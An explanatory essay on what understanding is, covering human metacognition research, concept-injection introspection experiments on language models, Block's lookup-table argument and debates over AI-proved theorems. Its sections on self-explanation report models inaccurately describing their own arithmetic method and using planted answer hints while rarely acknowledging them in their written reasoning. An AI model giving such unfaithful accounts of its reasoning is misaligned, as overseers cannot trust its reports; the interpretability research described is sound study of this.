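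Children are still poor judges of their own understanding when they start school. In 1977 the psychologist Ellen Markman gave children instructions for a card game and left out an essential part. The youngest, who were about six, knew what the sentences meant but often didn't notice that anything was wrong until they tried to play.

A defender can appeal to a kind of awareness that doesn't require a second thought about the first. Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a man counting his cigarettes. The man is thinking about the cigarettes and not about himself, but if you ask what he is doing, he says at once that he's counting. Sartre concluded that the man had been aware of counting all along, without reflecting on it. This awareness is part of the counting itself, so it doesn't lead to a regress. In the same way, the two-year-old might be aware of understanding the request while thinking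 only about her shoe.

Maybe she is, but her case lacks the evidence that made Sartre's example convincing, since she can't tell us what she was doing. If her awareness is a feeling, this version of the argument becomes the felt-quality version and has the same problems. If it consists in what she does, such as looking in the right cupboard and protesting when her father picks up her brother's shoe, a robot could do the same. If it is neither, it's hard to know what to look for in a translator.

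### Laundry, zips and anagrams

Premise 1 is that people who understand a language have the relevant kind of awareness. Psychologists have tested something close to this for knowledge of one's own understanding, by asking people how well they have understood a text and then checking whether they are right.

People can tell quite well whether they understand something when the difference is large. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a passage about arranging things into groups, which said that one pile may be enough and that it's better not to do too many at once. The words and grammar were easy, but without a topic the passage made very little sense. People who were told beforehand that it was about washing clothes rated it much easier to understand than the others did, and remembered more of it. Learning the topic afterwards didn't help. Like the man in the room, the people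 without the topic could tell that they weren't following.

People find it harder to judge which of several ordinary texts they have understood best. In a typical experiment, people read a few texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. The researchers then check whether each person's higher ratings go with higher scores. Here are made-up results for one reader.

| Text | Reader's rating out of 7 | Test score |
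|---|---|---|
| Glaciers | 6 | 70% |
| Bees | 5 | 80% |
| Inflation | 4 | 50% |
| Opera | 3 | 60% |

Four texts make six pairs. In four of the pairs, the text with the higher rating also has the higher score. In the other two, glaciers with bees and inflation with opera, the order is reversed. A common measure is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. A perfect judge would score 1, and somebody who guessed would average 0. Reviews that pool many such experiments have found that people do better than guessing, but not by much.

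One reason may be that people judge their understanding by clues, such as whether the subject is familiar, and don't inspect it directly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions Asher Koriat's similar 1997 finding that when people seem to look into their memories to see whether they have learned something, their judgment can depend on a shallow clue such as familiarity.

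Familiarity can mislead people about how well they understand something. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday things such as zips and flush toilets work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because many had discovered that they couldn't explain what they thought they understood. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

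Even a sudden feeling of insight can mislead people. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave people claims in which one word was an anagram. People were more likely to think a claim was true when solving its anagram gave them an "aha" moment, although unscrambling a word is no evidence for the claim. In later experiments, Hilary Grimmer and colleagues showed people lists of related words and then anagrams that looked as if they spelled another related word but didn't. People often gave the wrong answer and had an "aha" moment about it.

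These results mostly show that people can think they understand when they don't. That makes the feeling of knowing a poor guide, but it doesn't refute premise 3, which is only that there is no understanding *without* awareness of it. The evidence against premise 3 comes from people who understand but think they don't. The imaginary reader understood opera better than inflation and thought the reverse, but would presumably have said that both texts made some sense. A better counterexample is a pupil who tells the teacher that they haven't followed, but whose homework shows that they have. It would be odd to say that the pupil didn't understand until somebody marked the homework.

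### The pair on the right

Knowing that one understands is also different from knowing how one does it. People often explain how they reached a conclusion, and the explanation can be sincere but wrong.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed a number of studies in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behavior. In one, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the right. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation give a plausible cause, often the same one an onlooker would suggest, without having observed the real one.

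Language models do something similar. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes sentences about opposites, they also studied how it adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated roughly how large the answer would be, while another computed that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

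Experiments on language models offer a parallel to the stockings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always listed first. The models then tended to choose the first answer to new questions. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer, and the models used them but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning.

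The model may understand addition even though it describes its method wrongly. Most English speakers would say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few of them can state the rule they are following. If they make up a bad explanation, we conclude only that they are bad at explaining grammar. But the model's wrong description does show that we can't find out how a machine works just by asking it.

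### Injecting bread

Researchers can put a particular idea into a language model's internal activity and then ask the model whether it has noticed anything, which they can't do with people.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could detect and identify a word's pattern when it was added to their activity. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity after the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

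A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported noticing a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned dust could infer the injection from its own words. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the injection strength and network layer that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one.

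In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, after an injection of "amphitheaters", it used the word while denying that there was a thought, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. Stronger injections made the model ramble about the concept instead of answering the question.

Suppose that half the trials have an injection. If the model meets all the conditions for a success, we can be fairly confident that there was an injection, because the model gives few or no false alarms. If it doesn't meet them, the chance of an injection falls only from 50 per cent to 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44 per cent. Not meeting the conditions is weak evidence that there was no injection, for the same reason that lacking a certificate in Russian is weak evidence of not speaking Russian.

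Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what people mean by knowing what one is saying. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intended. It usually answered that the word was an accident. But if the researchers had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, it tended to answer that the word was intended. So the model seems to use its earlier activity as well as the text to judge whether a word was a mistake. The man in the room can't do even this modest kind of error monitoring in Chinese. He could tell that a character wasn't the one he wrote, but not that it made a strange reply.

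Other researchers have since found the main effect in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduces it in a much smaller model, Qwen-32B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected injections 38.2 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely across 500 concepts. It detected 55 of them at least 90 per cent of the time and 63 of them never. It did best on distinctive things such as garlic and thunderstorms, and worst on a mix that included irony, karma and pillows. Claude Opus 4.1 had done best on abstract words like "justice" and "betrayal", so the models don't seem to share one general ability to detect their own thoughts.

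Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 injected concepts in two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among answers that made sense, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected.

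Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual but not identify it, and then guess a common, concrete and pleasant word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened and then make up a plausible story about it. To test this further, they made the model output the injected word before asking the question. This improved how well it named the concept more than how well it detected an injection, which suggests that it does the two in different ways.

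The checks also show how easily such reports can mislead. At one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed, in 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than this, so the effect remains, but an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to some strange questions.

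### Detecting that something is odd

Singh and colleagues ask what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activity" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could answer every trial correctly by noticing only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

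This is a good objection to saying that the models detect interference with their internal activity as such, but it counts less clearly against all awareness of their own states. Someone who notices a strange taste is aware of it even if they don't know whether it comes from the tea or from their toothpaste. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from.

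Their deeper complaint is that accurate reports don't show that the model represents its own states. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain quantity gets too large. The rule could be very reliable, but it would be no more aware of the model's thoughts than a smoke alarm is of a fire. To find out whether a model represents its own states, researchers have to look at how it produces the report.

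Lindsey's definition of introspection includes this requirement. A model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must be internal rather than run through the model's own earlier words, and the model must represent *that* it is in the state before it says so. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four conditions and concludes that the model processes information about its internal state, and regulates how much of it to report, before it answers.

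Researchers have also tested whether a model can report on itself more accurately than an outsider could. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model, trained on the same examples, could predict it. In another, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that apparent self-knowledge may not require access to internal states, and proposes checking whether a model uses the same parts of its network for its decision and its report.

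Singh and colleagues found a case where no such access was necessary. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into groups by the activity they produced in a model, and had shown that the model could learn to predict the groups. But a simple classifier given only the sentences predicted the groups as well as the model did. Recognizing that "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something unkind may be enough to predict its group.

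A model can also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a state associated with pain changed a model's behaviour, and with training the model could name the state without error. Without that training, only one test produced more reports of the state than the comparison conditions did, by 2.2 percentage points.

Many of these studies used models well behind the best current ones, and Lindsey expected that introspection might improve as models became more capable. But a higher score wouldn't show that a model had experiences. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, point out that a system could monitor itself accurately without experiencing anything. They asked several open models more than a hundred questions about consciousness and feelings, and the answers were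 that humans were conscious but the models weren't. The researchers then examined the models' internal activity for signs that these denials were untruthful and found no clear evidence.

We also have no human score to compare with the 20 per cent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that experimenters can't set a particular representation in a person's head and ask about it, so they have to show the person something instead. If somebody could secretly insert the thought of bread into your mind, you might detect it every time, or you might mistake it for your own thought. Either way, you would understand the sign on the museum door equally well.

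## Understanding and very good procedural competence

If understanding is not a feeling, a set of associations or self-awareness, perhaps it is just being very good at the task. A machine that answers every question about hamburgers as well as a person who understands them would then understand them too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that this view is wrong.

### Aunt Bertha

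The machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are sensible. The list is finite, because English has a limited number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. When you type a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. After you reply, it picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

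Nobody could tell from the conversation that the machine only matches text, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other, which takes no skill at chess.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, not being clever. If the machine has no intelligence in this sense, it presumably doesn't understand what it prints. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

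This conclusion is narrower than Searle's. Searle thinks that running a program is never enough for understanding, whereas Block objects only to some ways of producing answers. Block allows that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems could be intelligent, even though engineers built it. He also accepts that Martians who talked as we do could be intelligent, even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

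Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple. The pun and the chess player suggest a different reason, that it relies on other people's intelligence. But he says in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine does talk oddly. If you ask it to tell you when your kettle boils, nothing it prints will depend on the kettle. Block could answer that this is a limit of the keyboard. He argues that a robot's senses could deliver a finite number of signals in a finite time, as a camera delivers pictures made of dots. Programmers could then list a response to every possible sequence of signals, including those a boiling kettle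 produces.

### Four hundred zeros

The list would be very long. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and we want every string of 100 words, which takes less than a minute to say. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but if just one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ sensible strings would remain. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He mentions that programmers could save space by using Basic English, which has 850 words, but that would only reduce the 10⁴⁰⁰ strings to about 10²⁹³.

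Block doesn't think the size matters. He is attacking the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, and one possible machine with that capacity but no intelligence is enough to refute the claim, even if nobody could ever build it.

Other philosophers and computer scientists think the size matters a great deal. Aaronson (2011) describes their argument against Searle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. They agree that a giant lookup table wouldn't understand its replies, but say that this is irrelevant because no such table could exist. They argue that to be small and fast enough to exist, a program would need the kinds of concepts and ways of learning and reasoning that we expect to find in a mind.

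The important difference is how fast the memory requirements grow. Every extra word makes the table 10,000 times larger. If a compact program needs memory in proportion to the square of the number of words, going from 100 words to 101 takes it from 10,000 units to 10,201. Computer scientists call the table's growth exponential and the program's polynomial. Aaronson finds it "extremely interesting" that this distinction might separate systems that understand from systems that don't, but is reluctant to take a position on whether it does.

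The idea is easier to accept if compactness is only evidence of understanding. A system that gives so many good answers from so little stored material must be doing something cleverer than looking them up. For example, a language model with 10¹¹ connection strengths has far too few to list 10⁴⁰⁰ strings. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accordingly says that training does not produce "a table of canned completions", but this leaves open what training does produce. Block suggested that a much smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people in long conversations, because people get bored and stop paying attention.

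The claim that understanding partly consists in compactness is harder to defend. Block discusses a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He points out that anyone who adopts it concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also asks whether the system has to avoid the explosion altogether or only delay it for long enough. Some version of his machine may qualify if delay is enough, but if it isn't, people may not qualify either, because human brains may only delay the explosion.

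Block adds examples of devices that might be efficient and still not think. One is a robot containing a computer with a description of your psychology. When somebody asks it who your favourite philosopher is, the computer works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and the robot makes that noise. Block doubts that manipulating a description of your thoughts amounts to having them, and imagines a tiny person who speaks only Chinese doing the computer's job. He admits this part of his case is incomplete. The virtual-mind reply also applies to it, since the tiny person's ignorance of English doesn't show that nobody in the robot understands English. The lookup table is a better example because it doesn't work anything out.

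### A stone down a well

The difference between competence and understanding also comes up in schools. Tom and Ruth have both learned that an object falls *d* = ½*gt*² metres in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 10. They drop a stone down a well and hear it hit the bottom after three seconds. Both work out that the well is ½ × 10 × 3² = 45 metres deep, and they would both get full marks in a test on the formula.

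Ruth can also work out the formula for herself, adapt it to a new case and explain its results, none of which Tom can do. The stone gains 10 metres per second of speed every second, so after three seconds it is moving at 30 metres per second. It started at 0 and sped up steadily, so its average speed was 15 metres per second, and in three seconds it fell 45 metres. If somebody throws the stone down at 5 metres per second instead of dropping it, Ruth adds the extra 15 metres. She can explain that a stone falls four times as far in twice the time because it falls for twice as long at twice the average speed.

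Most people would say that Ruth understands falling better than Tom does. Several philosophers have tried to explain this sort of difference in terms of abilities alone.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A person can know that drivers should brake before a bend and still not know how to drive. Ryle rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule in their heads, because they would need another rule for consulting it well, which leads to the kind of regress Wittgenstein described. In a passage Block quotes, Ryle says that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not causes.

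But Ryle didn't think every reliable performance was intelligent. He contrasted drill, which teaches people to do the same thing each time, with training, which teaches them to adjust what they do. Tom knows how to use the formula, but he has had something closer to drill. On Ryle's view, Ruth's understanding consists in what she can do when the problem changes, not in a hidden act that accompanies her calculations.

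Alison Hills gives a more exact list in her 2015 paper "Understanding Why", where she says that a person who understands why something is so has six abilities. In our example, the fact is that the stone falls four times as far in twice the time, and the reason is that its speed increases steadily. Her list also mentions similar facts, and one that fits our example is that a car travelling twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop if it brakes steadily. The table shows how Tom does on her list before and after he learns Ruth's explanation by heart, and how Ruth does.

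| Ability | Tom | Tom after memorising | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Explain the fact in one's own words | No | No | Yes |
| Work out the fact from the reason | No | Only by reciting it | Yes |
| Work out a similar fact from a similar reason | No | No | Yes |
| Give the reason for the fact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give the reason for a similar fact | No | No | Yes |

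Tom can use the memorised explanation to answer a question or two about the stone, but not to work out what happens with the car. Ruth can see that the faster car takes twice as long to stop and that its average speed while stopping is twice as high.

Hills writes about understanding *why*, while a translator only has to understand *what* a sentence means. But understanding a sentence is similar in that a person who understands "The horse is white" can apply it to horses they have never seen.

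Block's machine is a problem for both Ryle and Hills. If its programmers have done their job, the machine can, in conversation, explain the falling stone in new words and then deal with the car. Ryle says we shouldn't ask about causes, so it's hard for him to say what is wrong with the machine. Hills can say a little more, because she also requires a person who understands a fact to have the right beliefs about it and the reason for it. Her defenders can argue that the machine has no beliefs, but they would have to explain why without appealing only to what it can do.

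Tom has what Daniel Dennett calls "competence without comprehension". He credits the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce a wing even though nothing in the process knows what flying is, and Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what numbers are. Termites likewise build elaborate mounds even though no termite has a plan of the whole.

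Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences, rather than being a further ingredient that nature eventually added to competence. If so, Ruth comprehends more than Tom because she has more of the right competences. Dennett can also exclude the lookup table because, as Block reports in a footnote, he defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding the explosion of search.

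### Does Ruth just know more procedures?

Ruth worked out the depth of the well by averaging the first and last speeds and multiplying by the time. We could teach Tom this procedure. We could also give him a formula for thrown stones and another for braking cars. Whenever Ruth does something Tom can't, we could write down her steps and add them to his notebook. He would eventually do as well as Ruth on any list of problems we had thought of.

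So in one sense, Ruth just has more procedures than Tom. Someone without understanding could carry out each step in her reasoning. It doesn't help to say that Ruth knows which procedure to use, because we could give Tom instructions for choosing, and Ruth can't have a further rule for applying every rule she uses.

But Tom's notebook gets longer with each new kind of problem, while Ruth handles most of them with the same few ideas. The lookup table and the compact program differ in the same way, on a larger scale.

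Ruth's procedures are also connected in a way that Tom's aren't. Suppose they both forget the ½ in the formula and get 90 metres for the well. Tom has no reason to doubt the answer. Ruth can notice that the stone was moving at 30 metres per second when it landed, so it could have fallen 90 metres only if it had moved at that speed the whole way. It started from rest, so she knows 90 is too much.

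Aaronson gives another reason to care about how people's procedures fit together. You can probably confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by noticing that it is 40² − 3². But if someone had asked you for the prime factors of 1591, you might have been stuck, even though the answer is the same fact. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge, such as knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, is having a method that answers a large and perhaps unlimited set of questions in a reasonable time. People can have such a method for multiplying without having one for finding factors.

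If this is right, Ruth's understanding lies in how her procedures are organised. A few of them cover many cases, she can move from one to another, and a mistake in one shows up when she uses another. Someone who thinks she must have something else should say what it is. It could be a feeling, but we have described the difference between her and Tom without mentioning one.

This account has no sharp boundary between understanding and procedural competence. Tom understands a little about falling, since he knows that *t* stands for time and that wells have a depth. Ruth would look rather like Tom compared with a physicist, who could explain why heavy and light stones gain speed at the same rate.

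### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Researchers have also tried to distinguish understanding from procedural competence in machines. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances for certain times, while EQUATION calculates ½*gt*². On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83 per cent of the time and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. A fictional Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling better because it scores higher, while a fictional Dr Decode favours EQUATION because of how it works.

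Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree about all the facts. Chen and colleagues say the two doctors disagree about whether a good score *is* understanding or is only evidence of it. Accounts of understanding as ability equate it with performance. On what the researchers call model-based accounts, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how distance depends on time.

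Both kinds of account can favour EQUATION. On a model-based account, EQUATION represents the relation between time and distance, and LOOK-UP doesn't. On an ability-based account, we need a better test. If LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it can't give the distance an object falls in 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 31.25 metres. Many researchers therefore test models on problems that differ from their training data. Some philosophers, such as James Woodward, similarly require people to be able to say what would have happened if things had been different.

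Each kind of account has its own difficulty. If someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation perfectly but they kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say they understood it. A system can also perform well with a bad model. One that researchers trained on taxi journeys predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained streets that couldn't exist. A driver relying on that map would manage ordinary trips but have trouble when a road was closed.

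Chen and colleagues also consider adding requirements about a system's history or experiences. They remark that the experience requirement doesn't readily explain the difference between EQUATION and LOOK-UP. Nobody supposes that either system feels anything, yet EQUATION seems to have something that LOOK-UP lacks. This is a good reason to think at least part of what people mean by "understanding" has nothing to do with feeling.

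The researchers don't choose between the accounts, because they think the best one depends on what we want from the machine. Performance may be all that matters in a tool, but we might want more from a therapist. This advice is sensible for engineers but less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a rule-following translator understands, since the answer may be yes on one account and no on another.

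Beckmann and Queloz defend a model-based account of understanding in language models that has three levels. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it connects different ways of referring to the same thing, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the Golden Gate Bridge. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it connects such concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks how the facts change. It has *principled understanding* if it finds a rule that unifies many facts, so that it no longer has to store each one. Tom has the concepts of time and distance and knows some facts about stones, but Ruth has found a principle.

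The best evidence for the third level comes from small networks like the one that learned clock arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz report that such a network usually becomes simpler inside when it stops relying on memorised examples, according to measures such as the length of its shortest possible description. Tom would make roughly the same change if he worked out Ruth's method and threw away his notebook. The finding also fits the idea that compactness is a sign of understanding.

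According to Beckmann and Queloz, large language models also store passages word for word, count which words tend to follow which, and use shallow rules of thumb alongside the more general methods. A model may use several of these mechanisms at once, and it might add numbers by a general method but answer a riddle by remembering it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task instead of whether language models understand in general.

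### A rhyme that doesn't rhyme

Testing a model's answers is usually easier than tracing its mechanisms. GPT-4 scored within the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, and Chen and colleagues ask whether it therefore understands the law. An exam can include only a few questions, and we trust it because people who answer those correctly can usually answer many others.

In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued that this trust may be misplaced for language models, because models can misunderstand things in ways that people don't. They called the result "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to fill in a missing word in a poem with that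 scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. They then asked whether the word rhymed, and it correctly said no.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then scored how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly, on a scale from 0 for no mistakes to 1 for doing no better than chance. The models averaged 0.55 when deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 both when producing an example and when editing one. In a separate test, the models produced an example of a concept and then judged whether it was one. Some models often rejected their own examples, while others almost never did.

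Most of the models tested were from 2024, and the best current models are far more capable, so the error rates may be much lower now. The tests still show that a model can explain a concept it can't use, as GPT-4o did with the rhyme scheme. Tom's case is the reverse, since he can use his formula but can't explain it.

Small changes to a familiar problem can have the same effect. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered "chocolate" when asked what this person thinks is in the bag. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". Ullman concluded that models like this probably weren't reasoning about other people's beliefs.

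Later researchers found that models made many fewer mistakes on such problems when the text stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. This suggests that the models lacked information about transparent bags rather than about beliefs. Ruth would also get the depth of the well wrong if nobody had told her that the stone landed on a ledge. A wrong answer shows that something is missing, but finding out what often takes several more questions.

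Passing these tests doesn't prove understanding either, since Block's machine would pass any of them, though no real system works the way that machine does. If a model keeps answering questions that nobody has asked before, it can't be looking up the answers, and the more varied the questions, the fewer tricks could explain its success. The tests also can't rule out a being that behaves perfectly and feels nothing, but that is a separate problem.

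### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

Until recently, nobody could prove a major open theorem without understanding a great deal of mathematics, but AI systems have now proved several. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which accepts that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

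The medallists object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". They don't define understanding, but they describe how it used to follow from a solution. Mathematicians would study the new methods, discuss them in talks and simplify them, until students could learn them from a textbook. Some of the ideas would eventually become tools that everybody uses.

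A simple theorem shows how a proof can lack insight. If eleven pigeons fly into ten holes, at least two must share a hole. Each pigeon can go into any of ten holes, so there are 10¹¹ arrangements, or 100 billion. A computer could check them all and find that two pigeons share a hole in every one. This would be a valid proof, but anyone who notices that there are more pigeons than holes doesn't need it. They can also see that the same is true of 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes, where there are 10³⁰⁰³ arrangements, far too many to check. Aaronson mentions that when programmers gave this puzzle to the standard logic-solving programs of the time, the programs kept trying arrangements without finding the simple reason why none could give every pigeon its own hole.

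People can also gain insight without a proof. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with the cubes, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and wrote down the differences between neighbours, 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that if you start with the *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you eventually get the same number, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, over and over. He didn't prove Fermat's theorem or this rule, but he says he learned a lot from the attempt.

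Proofs and understanding have never been the same thing, but proving a famous theorem was excellent evidence of understanding as long as nobody could do it without understanding. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. The medallists similarly complain that if companies aim at solutions, we can no longer assume that anybody has learned much when one appears.

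The medallists are mostly concerned with what *people* understand, which is an old concern in mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites the Fields medallist William Thurston, who thought the question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. Someone with this view could accept that a machine understood its proof perfectly and still be disappointed if no person did.

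Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups took several decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

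This is a fair point about individuals, but somebody wrote each part of the classification and presumably understood that part, so the community collectively understood it. When a machine produces a proof, there may at first be nobody who understands any of it. Nguyen's comparison depends on people interpreting the proofs afterwards, and the medallists worry that solutions will arrive faster than people can interpret them.

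The declaration doesn't deny that the machine itself could understand the proof. It even refers to "AI-conceived ideas", though it says these would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

The proofs are some evidence that it could. A long proof is a string of symbols, and there are too many possible strings to try them all, so a system that finds a proof must have good ways of choosing what to try. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that people were still vastly better than computers at noticing the patterns that make a puzzle easy. That advantage has clearly shrunk. But we can't tell from a single proof whether the system's methods are general, like Ruth's, or whether it tried a great many approaches until one passed the checks.

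To find out, we could ask the system to do the things that the medallists value besides finding solutions, such as simplifying its proof, identifying the step that contains the new idea, using that idea on a different problem, or suggesting a question worth asking next. In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain limited in other ways. Nobody has shown that AI must remain limited in those ways. If a system could do all of these things reliably, it would understand mathematics on Ryle's, Hills's and Dennett's accounts, and we would need a very good reason to say that it was only following procedures.

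In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", as they do for proofs. A machine might learn to write these too. We could then judge the explanations partly by whether students who read them can do what Ruth does, which we already know how to test.
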